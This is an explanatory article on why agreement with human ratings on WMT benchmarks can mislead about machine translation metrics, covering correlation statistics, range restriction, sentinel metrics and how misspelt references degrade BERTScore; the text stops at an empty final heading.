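# Why agreement with human ratings on standard benchmarks can mislead about automatic text evaluation metrics

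## What automatic metrics are and how they are validated

An automatic text evaluation metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text. The best-known metrics come from machine translation, though similar programs exist for summaries, dialogue and other generated text. Human ratings remain the standard, but collecting them is slow and expensive. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes how researchers resort to metrics instead, to track day-to-day progress and to tune systems automatically.

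Metric scores are used to rank translation systems, filter training data and train models. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly meeting that runs the field's main competitions, first ranked its 2025 translation systems by metrics, before the human ratings were available. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that this ranking might favour systems that produce several translations and use a metric to pick among them. Developers also filter training data by removing sentence pairs that score below a cut-off; WMT (2026) mentions two established tools for this, Bicleaner and Zipporah. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model using a metric in place of human preferences. Human raters confirmed the improvement in that case, but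 this kind of training can also pass the metric's mistakes on to the system.

### One output, four kinds of score

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) gives a small example of scoring a translation. The Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano.", and the system's translation, called the output, is "I don't speak Spanish!" The correct English, "We don't speak Italian.", can serve as the reference, the human-written text that a program compares with the output. The output gets a score of 25%.

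A string-based metric counts what the output and the reference share. Punctuation aside, the two texts here have four words each. Only "don't" and "speak" match, and they are adjacent in both texts. BLEU combines word counts like these with a penalty for outputs that are too short, while chrF counts runs of characters instead. Each metric produces a single number. BLEU would give the output the same score if "Spanish" were replaced with "Tuesday".

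An embedding-based metric takes the same two texts but passes them through a pretrained language model, which turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. BERTScore, the best-known metric of this kind, matches tokens from the two texts by the similarity of their vectors and computes a score from those similarities. "Spanish" and "Italian" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably close and the output earns some credit for the pair. The method is meant to give such credit to paraphrases, but here it is arguably a fault because the swap changes the meaning.

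Trained metrics also start from a language model, but their developers train it further on past outputs and human ratings of those outputs. COMET-22 predicts the human score from the source, the output and the reference. CometKiwi, a related metric, does not use the reference.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate text. The prompt usually contains the source and the output to be rated, and sometimes a reference or a list of criteria. The judge returns a score and often a written explanation, which *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats as typical of this family. Two of the judges at WMT in 2025 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and o3.

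BLEU and chrF do not use a language model, while the other three families of metrics do. Much of the concern about benchmarks comes from this difference.

### How a benchmark comes about

A standard benchmark is a public set of outputs with human ratings. For the 2025 benchmark, the WMT organisers collected source texts from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts, and gathered translations from around 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs. Human raters and the competing metrics then scored the outputs, and the organisers measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed. The traditional measure of agreement is a correlation. A metric that agrees well with the raters counts as validated.

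According to Lavie and colleagues, the organisers used a program to pick source passages that were hard to translate, and chose the systems partly by their scores on automatic metrics. Raters saw only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF, so the rated texts are not a random sample. These choices save rating effort and are sensible if the aim is to tell good systems apart, but they mean that metrics influenced the selection of the data used to validate metrics. For 2026 the organisers planned to have people rate every system, but they also gave up references written from scratch. According to WMT (2026), the references in that year's test are machine translations that people have corrected or that people or programs have selected.

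The ratings come from three main methods. In Direct Assessment (DA), the rater reads a passage and gives it one score from 0 to 100. WMT adopted DA as its official method in 2017. It is cheap because any competent bilingual speaker can do it.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires expert raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in each passage, up to a limit of five, and label each with a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the passage's score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A perfect passage scores 0, and one too garbled to analyse scores 25, the worst possible. A rater who marked "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error would give the Italian example 10.1.

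Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines elements of both methods. The rater marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Error Span Annotation*, mainly to reduce cost, since rating a passage by MQM can cost up to ten times as much as rating it by DA. They also objected to adding up penalties, because if a passage with two major errors scores −10, the same passage written out twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse. In their ESA examples, a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data got 70%, and a gardening sentence in which chard had turned into lard got 17%. On English–German outputs from 2023, ESA put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings did, and DA did clearly worse.

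The newest variant shows raters several translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that showing three at a time cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. They also measured how much raters disagree, which matters because no metric can match human scores much more closely than the raters match each other. In the main trial, two professional translators who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. When one translator unknowingly scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points.

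The choice of raters can also change how systems rank. When Freitag and colleagues had translators re-rate English–German outputs from WMT's 2020 news task, one of the human translations rose from tenth place out of ten to third. Most automatic metrics agreed better with the new MQM ranking than WMT's own human scores did, which is evidence that good metrics can be more reliable than hasty raters on news text.

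### Passages and whole systems

A metric can agree with human raters at the segment level or the system level. A segment is WMT's term for a single passage, which was one sentence in its older data and is now several. Segment-level agreement means that the metric scores individual segments as the raters do. System-level agreement means that the metric and the raters put the systems in the same order when each system's segment scores are averaged. The invented scores below are for two systems, A and B, that translated the same three passages.

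| | Raters: A | Raters: B | Metric: A | Metric: B | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 90 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No |
| Passage 2 | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | No |
| Passage 3 | 90 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.65 | Yes |
| System average | 80 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes |

This metric picks the wrong translation for two out of three passages but still picks the right system. Averaging hides errors in different directions because they offset each other, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as always scoring one system's style too low.

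Choosing between two systems requires system-level agreement, while filtering data or training a model on metric scores requires segment-level agreement, because each score has its own effect. System-level agreement is also measured on far fewer data points. Kocmi and colleagues' comparison had over 2,000 rated segments, but its 13 translations per passage yield only 78 pairs of systems, so one pair in the wrong order changes the accuracy by 1.28 percentage points.

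### The argument about familiar text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of raw text, without human ratings, and thereby learns which words occur together and in what contexts. The text comes mostly from the internet, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues mention Wikipedia, search results, blogs and Reddit posts as sources. News articles resemble the more edited part of this text. They use standard spelling, cover public events, and name people and places that mostly have encyclopaedia entries. For years, WMT's benchmarks consisted largely of news, and its general translation task was formerly the news translation task (WMT, 2026).

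Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, built an argument on this resemblance. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. People trust embedding-based metrics because the scores correlate well with human ratings on standard benchmarks.
2. The texts in those benchmarks come from domains (kinds of text, each with its own subject, vocabulary and style) similar to the pretraining text of the metrics' own language models.
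3. People will also use the metrics on text from very different domains, with words that the pretraining text lacks.
4. A correlation that holds on familiar text may not hold on unfamiliar text.
5. Therefore the benchmark results leave it unclear how reliable the metrics are in those other domains.

The paper leaves the fourth step implicit, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The step assumes only that the correlation might change, so it is a weak assumption and easier to defend.

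The conclusion, that evidence is missing, is equally modest. The premises don't imply that a metric fails on, say, patient leaflets. If someone had a few hundred leaflets rated and found that BERTScore does as well there as on news, the argument would still have been sound, because nobody knew that beforehand. Showing that a metric fails takes an experiment. Vu and colleagues ran one with misspelt text, and its results should be considered separately from the argument that motivated it.

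The second premise, that the domains are similar, is the most open to attack because Vu and colleagues assert it without measuring it. It was plausible for their 2019 data but has become less so since. The 2024 benchmark, which has nearly 50,000 outputs according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), covered literary and social media text as well as news, and so did the 2025 benchmark. Pretraining text also includes informal writing, so a model trained on Reddit has been exposed to plenty of slang and careless spelling. Both facts narrow the gap between benchmark text and the text people care about, but they don't close it for text from a hospital or a patent office.

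Unlike embedding-based metrics, BLEU and chrF have no pretraining text, so the second premise doesn't apply to them. But their benchmark correlations come from the same narrow range of domains, which raises a similar doubt. For trained metrics the resemblance is even closer, because the test may look like their training ratings as well as their pretraining text. COMET-22 was trained on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, and WMT points entrants in the 2026 task to labelled data from nearly every earlier year. For LLM judges the premise is hard to assess, because their pretraining text is so broad that few kinds of writing are plainly outside it.

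### Unfamiliar words, odd spelling and different standards

Vu and colleagues write of "new and noisy domains" together, and the phrase runs together several problems that can occur separately.

One problem is unfamiliar vocabulary. A new drug name in a medical abstract has a correct spelling and a precise meaning, but it appeared rarely or never in the language model's training data, and the model splits it into fragments. How useful the resulting vectors are depends on how much the model can infer from the fragments and the surrounding words.

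With noisy spelling, by contrast, the word is familiar and only its form is odd, as in "agrrement", an example from Vu and colleagues. A human reader hardly slows down, and a rater may or may not take points off. The model, however, receives a string of fragments that rarely appeared in that order in its training data.

What counts as good text can also change between domains, even when the words are all familiar. WMT's 2026 translation task comes with instructions for each domain, on formality or keeping the writer's voice, for example, and a translation that ignores them counts as wrong. A chatty tone that suits a social media post would be a fault in a news report. A metric could have excellent vectors for every word in both and still give the wrong score because it gives the wrong weight to features such as tone.

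This distinction affects what an experiment can show. Vu and colleagues wanted to study new domains, but the human ratings they needed existed only for standard ones. They therefore corrupted the spelling of the references in WMT data, reasoning that this raises the number of unknown tokens, as a new domain would. They count a token as unknown if BERT, the language model behind the original BERTScore, either replaces it with a placeholder or splits it into pieces. By that definition, "pre-trained", a misspelt "agreement" and a drug name are all unknown. The experiment tests noisy spelling directly but unfamiliar vocabulary only by analogy, since a correctly spelt rare word may be much easier for a model to handle than a common word with symbols in the middle. Because the human ratings stay the same throughout, the experiment also cannot detect a change in rating standards.

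## Why a correlation describes the data it was measured on

An agreement figure compares the raters' scores with the metric's scores on a set of outputs, so it depends on which outputs are in the set as well as on how good the metric is. A metric can have a high figure on one set and a low figure on another even if its errors are no larger on the second. How much the figure changes between sets depends partly on which statistic is used.

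### The statistics in use

WMT ranked metrics at the system level by Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020. It measures how close two lists of scores come to a straight-line relationship. Write h for a human score, m for the metric's score for the same item, and h̄ and m̄ for the two averages. Then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Pearson's correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The formula uses only each score's distance from its list's average, divided by the typical distance in that list, so r doesn't depend on the level or scale of the metric's scores. A metric that rates every output 20 points too high gets the same r as one that rates them all correctly. The error doesn't affect comparisons between two systems, but it matters to a developer who filters training data with a fixed cut-off.

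Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. It looks at every possible pair of items and counts the pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, C / (C + D). *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for pairs of systems, because researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. WMT adopted it the same year. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two contain the same information, and an accuracy of 80% is a tau of 0.6. Both statistics ignore the size of differences. If raters put two systems 0.1 points apart, ordering that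 pair wrongly counts as much as ordering the best and worst systems wrongly.

Thompson and colleagues' own statistic, soft pairwise accuracy, replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair with a degree of confidence. For two systems, a program randomly swaps their scores on some of the segments, recalculates the difference between the averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable. The program does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and then computes

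SPA = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose the raters' p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. Pairwise accuracy scores the metric 0 on this pair because the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, while soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) scores it 0.9. But p-values barely change once a difference is clear, so SPA treats a small, reliable advantage much like a huge one. Thompson and colleagues also note that shuffling scores within one test set does not show how a metric would perform in another domain.

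At the segment level, ties become important. In WMT's English–German data from 2022, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source had identical MQM scores, usually because neither contained an error. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, objected that no version of Kendall's tau then in use gave a metric credit for recognising such a tie. Their segment accuracy does:

accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both lists) / all pairs

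Metrics that produce long decimals almost never give two translations the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. A program tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. In one of their examples, raters give six translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a metric gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The metric is right on 9 of the 15 pairs, or 60%. A threshold of 1 gains three correct ties and loses two real differences, which raises accuracy to 67%, and no other threshold does better.

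The accuracy still does not reflect how large a misjudged difference was, and the threshold comes from the same data as the final figure. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, showed that taking the threshold from the same data favours metrics with finely graded scores. They added tiny random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge that outputs MQM-style penalties. After they removed all human ties from the data, the randomised copy would have ranked second and the original second to last.

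The share of ties also determines how high a useless metric can score. On the 2022 English–German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie got 53.4% accuracy, and the best real metric got 60.5%. On the 2023 data for the same languages, a metric that gave all translations of a source the same score got only 23.1%. So a metric with 55% accuracy would barely beat the dummy metric on the 2022 data, but its score would be respectable on the 2023 data.

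Lavie and colleagues report that WMT's official statistics in 2025 were soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments. Older metrics were validated with other statistics and on different data. BLEU's developers reported Pearson's r for whole systems on Chinese–English translation, while BERTScore's used both Pearson and Kendall on several WMT years, image captions and paraphrases. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed such validations in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* and concluded that the published correlations are not directly comparable.

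*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a newer statistic to estimate the share of human ratings that a metric can save when people rate some outputs and the metric scores many more. For each pair of systems, the paper takes the difference between their scores on every segment, correlates the raters' differences with the metric's, and squares the correlation. It then averages the results over all pairs. An average of 0.4 means about 40% fewer rated segments for the same precision. Because squaring removes the sign, a metric that consistently scores in the opposite direction from the raters can do well, so the statistic does not measure agreement.

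### Range restriction

Suppose that a metric's score m equals the true quality q of an output plus an error e that has nothing to do with the quality:

m = q + e

Let σ(q) be the spread (standard deviation) of quality among the outputs and σ(e) the spread of the errors. Because the errors are independent of quality, the covariance of m and q is σ(q)², and the variance of m is σ(q)² + σ(e)². Pearson's r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

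r = σ(q)² / [σ(q) × √(σ(q)² + σ(e)²)] = σ(q) / √(σ(q)² + σ(e)²)

The metric's accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is σ(e), the typical distance between its score and the true quality. But r depends only on the ratio of σ(e) to the spread of quality. The last column of this table assumes that quality and errors are both normally distributed.

| Spread of quality | Spread of errors | r | Pairs in the right order |
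|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 85% |

The metric in the second row is just as accurate as the one in the first, but its r is half as high because the outputs are more alike. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Pairwise accuracy also falls, so switching to a rank statistic does not solve the problem. The third row shows the opposite problem, because r is unchanged even though the errors are twice as large.

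Noise in the human ratings makes this worse. If the raters also make independent errors with a spread of 1, the first two correlations fall from 0.89 to 0.80 and from 0.45 to 0.20. Even an error-free metric would get only 0.89 and 0.45 against the same raters. For this reason, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that benchmark organisers publish an upper bound on the accuracy a metric could reach with their data.

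The same metric can agree with human raters more or less often depending on which systems are compared. In a 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues, COMET, the forerunner of COMET-22, agreed with the raters on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs of systems. On the 1,176 pairs where the raters saw the clearest difference (p below 0.001), COMET agreed with them 99.2% of the time. BLEU's agreement rose from 74.6% to 94.6%. Some of the increase comes from removing pairs where the raters' own preference was close to chance, but a user who compares two similar systems faces exactly such pairs.

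Range restriction may also explain a 2019 result that seemed to show that metrics could not judge good translation. For 7 of 18 language pairs, WMT's organisers found that correlations fell as they removed the weaker systems, and approached zero or turned negative among the best four. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked this by moving a window of four systems along the whole ranking. On German–English, BLEU's r was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Correlations were just as unstable among weak systems, with no consistent trend by quality. When four systems are this close in quality, chance can decide their order, so the 2019 result is weak evidence that metrics fail on strong systems in particular.

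### One very bad system

A narrow range of quality among the systems tested lowers r, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings, and a single extreme system can raise it. In an invented example, a metric's scores for systems A to E are unrelated to their human ratings, but r rises when system F is included because both the metric and the human raters score it far below the rest.

| System | Raters | Metric |
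|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 81 |
| B | 72 | 82 |
| C | 74 | 79 |
| D | 76 | 84 |
| E | 78 | 80 |
| F | 30 | 50 |

For A to E alone, r is exactly 0 and pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. With F included, r is 0.98, because F is so far below both averages that it supplies 83% of the sum in the formula's numerator. Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive but still rises to 67%, because F adds five easy pairs.

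Mathur and colleagues found almost the same thing in WMT's 2019 English–German data, where two of the 22 systems were much worse than the rest. YiSi-2, an embedding-based metric that compares the output with the source instead of a reference, had an r of 0.92 with all 22 systems and −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU's r fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and that of ESIM, a trained metric, fell from 0.99 to 0.93. A reader who saw only the correlations on the full data would have thought BLEU was nearly as good as ESIM and YiSi-2 was not far behind.

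To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure how far each system's human score is from the median. They divide this by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and discard a system if the result exceeds 2.5 in either direction. In the example, F's value is −9.7, and no other system's value exceeds 1.2 in either direction. The test uses only human scores because a rule that also used metric scores might remove the metric's worst mistakes.

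However, removing outliers can hide a metric's serious errors. On Gujarati–English, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a high score, and removing that outlier raised the metric's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. A user would want to know about such an error, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

### Easy and hard segments

Segment-level statistics also depend on which translations are compared with each other. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three options: pool all translations and compute one correlation, compute one for each source segment and average them, or compute one for each system and average those. The choice matters because some segments are harder to translate than others. Here, three systems translate three segments, and a made-up metric estimates each segment's difficulty from the source alone.

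| Segment | Raters: A | Raters: B | Raters: C | Metric, for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 85 | 70 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 45 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |

Pooling all nine translations gives an r of 0.80. Grouping by system also gives 0.80 on average, because each system's translations still come from segments of different difficulty. Yet the metric cannot say which of two translations of a segment is better, and it gives all three systems the same average. Grouping by source segment exposes this. Within a row the metric's score never changes, so it has no correlation with the raters. (Strictly, r is undefined there, and Perrella and colleagues report it as zero.)

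Hard segments do get worse translations, so this metric might be useful to someone who wants to know which passages of a document need checking. It only becomes misleading when people take the 0.80 as evidence that it can evaluate translations.

### Sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues tested whether such a metric would score well on WMT's data. They built three sentinel metrics that lack information needed to judge a translation. One receives only the source, one only the reference, and one only the output. They trained all three on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2022, using XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET-22. The source-only and reference-only sentinels must give every translation of a segment the same score. The output-only sentinel can judge fluency and grammar but cannot check whether the meaning is right.

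They then entered the sentinels in WMT's 2023 comparison. The table gives Pearson's r for Chinese–English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics that don't differ significantly can share a rank, so the pooled column has 24 ranks and the other has 14.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Grouped by source segment |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) |
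| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) |
| BLEU | 0.119 (19) | 0.208 (11) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) |

When scores from all segments were pooled, a program that never received the translation did better than COMET and GPT-4. Grouping the scores by segment moved that program to the bottom and GEMBA-MQM from seventh to first. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GEMBA-MQM rose because GPT-4 was not specifically trained on human ratings, and so was less likely to have learned clues about difficulty from them.

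Leading trained metrics may use the same clues. XCOMET-Ensemble, a successor to COMET, correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the raters (0.650). It almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although raters considered many of these perfect or nearly perfect. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because XCOMET-Ensemble and the sentinels are similar models trained on much the same data, which would make their scores alike anyway. Range restriction probably also explains part of XCOMET-Ensemble's drop, since translations of one segment tend to differ less in quality than translations of different segments. It cannot explain why GEMBA-MQM barely moved or why chrF rose.

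When correlations are grouped by segment, each one has only one point per system, and they no longer measure whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones across different sources. Developers need a metric that can do this when they filter training data. The grouped correlation is the relevant one for choosing among several translations of the same sentence.

Researchers have since used sentinels to check the statistics themselves. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) propose a segment-level statistic based on differences between scores, and judge it partly by whether it ranks the sentinels low. WMT included two sentinels among its baselines in 2025.

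### From one domain to another

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two good, similar translation systems for its patient leaflets, using a metric that correlated highly with human ratings on news. Because the benchmark covered a wide range of systems, perhaps including a terrible one, the metric will pick the wrong system for the hospital more often than the correlation suggests, even if its errors are no larger on leaflets than on news. A high correlation can therefore fail to carry over even when the new text has no unfamiliar words or odd spellings. If the metric also relies on clues such as sentence length, those clues may be less reliable on leaflets, where long sentences may be standard warnings that every system translates well.

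The reverse mistake is to blame the metric for any drop in correlation. Suppose its r is 0.89 on news, where quality has a spread of 2, and 0.45 on leaflets. By the formula above, the spread of the errors could still be 1 on leaflets while the spread of quality falls to 0.5. Or the spread of quality could still be 2 while the spread of the errors rises from 1 to 4. The two correlations alone don't show whether the metric is as accurate on leaflets as on news or its errors have four times the spread.

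The spread of the human ratings in each domain helps to separate these cases, provided that raters use the scale in the same way and are about equally consistent. Scoring the same outputs with a string-based metric, as in some of the experiments on new domains, is another check. If errors are independent of quality, a narrower range lowers both metrics' correlations but cannot reverse their order. So if a trained metric beats chrF on news but loses to it on leaflets by more than chance would explain, range restriction alone does not account for the result.

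## How unfamiliar spellings break embedding-based metrics

A metric's correlation with human ratings can fall on new text because the metric makes larger errors or because the outputs are more alike. Vu and colleagues ruled out the second cause by changing only the spelling of the references and keeping the outputs and human ratings fixed, so any fall in correlation meant that the metric's scores had become worse. They tested BERTScore, and the steps of its computation show where a misspelling affects the score.

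### How BERTScore computes a score

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) first splits both texts into tokens. Each language model has a fixed list of tokens. BERT's list includes common words whole, and its tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) breaks any other word into shorter pieces from the list.

BERT then turns the tokens into vectors in a series of layers, 12 in its base version and 24 in its large one. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's vectors for all the tokens in the text, so a token's vector depends more and more on the words around it. BERTScore uses the vectors from only one layer.

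For a reference token with vector x and an output token with vector y, the cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program computes it for every pair of reference and output tokens. Here are invented similarities for the reference "They reached agreement" and the output "They made a deal".

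| | They | made | a | deal | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| reached | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| agreement | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best in column | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 | |

Each token gets the similarity of its best match in the other text. The matching is greedy, which means that several tokens can share the same partner. Recall is the average over the reference tokens, and it falls when the output leaves something out:

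R = (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.85

Precision is the average over the output tokens, and it falls when the output adds something:

P = (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.35 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.725

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 0.78

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation. Users can also give more weight to tokens that few of the references contain, or rescale the scores so that random pairs of sentences get about 0. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of the outputs.

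BERTScore works well on clean text. On German–English segments from WMT's 2018 data, it reached a Kendall's tau of 0.550, against 0.415 for BLEU. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, closely reproduced the original results with BERT-base, getting an average of 0.354 over seven language pairs where the original figure was 0.353.

### A layer chosen on clean text

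Zhang and colleagues chose which layer supplies BERTScore's vectors by testing each model's layers on WMT's 2016 human ratings and keeping the one whose scores agreed best with the raters. They chose layer 9 for BERT-base, layer 18 for BERT-large and layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the model they recommend for English. So human ratings determined one of BERTScore's settings, even though it wasn't trained on them.

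Choosing one layer out of 12 carries little risk of overfitting. The larger problem is that the 2016 references had ordinary spelling, so the comparison did not measure how well each layer handles unusual spelling.

The same weakness appears in text without added noise. MoverScore, a similar metric that pairs tokens to minimise the total distance between the two texts, by default keeps only the first piece of a split word and drops punctuation. Chen and colleagues found these settings best for English segments, but best in only 2 of 16 cases for other languages. The treatment of word pieces mattered most in Turkish and Russian, where words take many endings.

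Users who have ratings for their own language can use them to choose the layer again. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tried 144 versions of BERTScore on six Indian languages, combining four language models, 12 layers and three scores (precision, recall and F1). Recall from layer 8 of IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, agreed best with their raters. They used the same ratings to pick this version and to calculate its reported correlation, so that figure is probably a little too high.

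### How one wrong letter spreads

Suppose the reference contains a typo and reads "They reached agrrement". The misspelt word is not on BERT's list, so the tokenizer might break it into "agr", "re" and "ment". The similarities, again invented, could then look like this.

| | They | made | a | deal | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| reached | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
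| agr | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| re | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ment | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best in column | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 | |

Recall falls from 0.85 to 0.55, precision from 0.725 to 0.59 and F1 from 0.78 to 0.57. None of the three pieces has a close match, and they make up three of the five tokens in the recall average. The values for "They" and "reached" also fall, although their spelling is the same, because BERT computes their vectors from the whole text.

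A misspelt reference does harm because the metric no longer distinguishes a right word from a wrong one. Lower scores alone would not matter, since Kendall's tau depends only on order and every translation of a source is compared with the same misspelt reference. Suppose a second output is "They made a mess", and "mess" has a similarity of 0.45 with "agreement", 0.40 with "agr", 0.45 with "ment" and at most 0.35 with every other token. With the clean reference this output scores 0.67, well below the 0.78 for "They made a deal". With the misspelt reference both score 0.57. In practice the two scores would rarely tie exactly, but chance resemblances between fragments and words would decide which was higher.

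In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how many tokens a small error changes. When about a tenth of the characters were wrong, each wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. But this count doesn't fully measure the damage, because deleting words moved the vectors about three times as far as changing characters did when both changed the same number of tokens.

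Misspellings also increase the number of tokens the model has to process. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), simulated typing errors at a rate of 40% increased BERT's token count by 29 to 30%.

Vu and colleagues suggest that the disturbance builds up from layer to layer, because each layer mixes the vectors of damaged tokens into those of their neighbours. They illustrate this with the output "This could possibly be the cause of the fire." and a reference in which look-alike symbols replace some of the letters. Words that the two texts share still have high similarities in the first layer, but low ones in layer 9, the default for BERT-base. This is only one example, but the results for whole layers are consistent with it.

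### Results with corrupted references

For their main experiment, Vu and colleagues used WMT's 2019 data for translation into English from German, Finnish, Gujarati, Kazakh, Lithuanian, Russian and Chinese. It contains about 281,000 comparisons between translations, derived from DA ratings. They corrupted the references with five kinds of attack:

- inserting symbols between letters, as in "c/o/me";
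- removing vowels;
- replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard;
- respelling words by sound, as in "agrimand";
- replacing letters with symbols that look similar, which they call the visual attack.

A setting from 0 to 0.3 controls the probability that an attack changes each letter. A check on whether the attacks worked as intended found that the number of unknown tokens per segment rose with this setting for all five. A word split into four pieces counts as one unknown token, so the count measures how many words are split, not how many pieces each is split into.

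The experiments used BERTScore with BERT-base, BERT-large and three sizes of ByT5. ByT5 works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of a list of words. Each unaccented English letter takes one byte. A wrong letter changes that byte, or adds a few if the new symbol takes several, and leaves the bytes for the other letters unchanged.

With clean references, BERT-large had the highest average tau, 0.325, and ByT5-small the lowest, 0.290. The difference is small, since BERT-large ranked about 66% of pairs as the raters did and ByT5-small about 65%. Corrupting the references reversed the advantage. Under the visual attack at 0.3, BERT-base fell from 0.318 to 0.033, or from 66% of pairs to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. ByT5-small fell only from 0.290 to 0.264. BERT-large also dropped steeply, so a developer who chose the model with the best benchmark result would have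 chosen one of the least robust. Vu and colleagues report the same pattern for the other four attacks.

The average hides differences between languages. For BERT-base on attacked text, tau was slightly negative for German, Finnish, Gujarati and Lithuanian, and 0.024 for Russian. Nearly all of the remaining agreement came from Kazakh (0.149) and Chinese (0.126), two of the three language pairs with the highest agreement on clean text.

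### What the layer and the bytes each contribute

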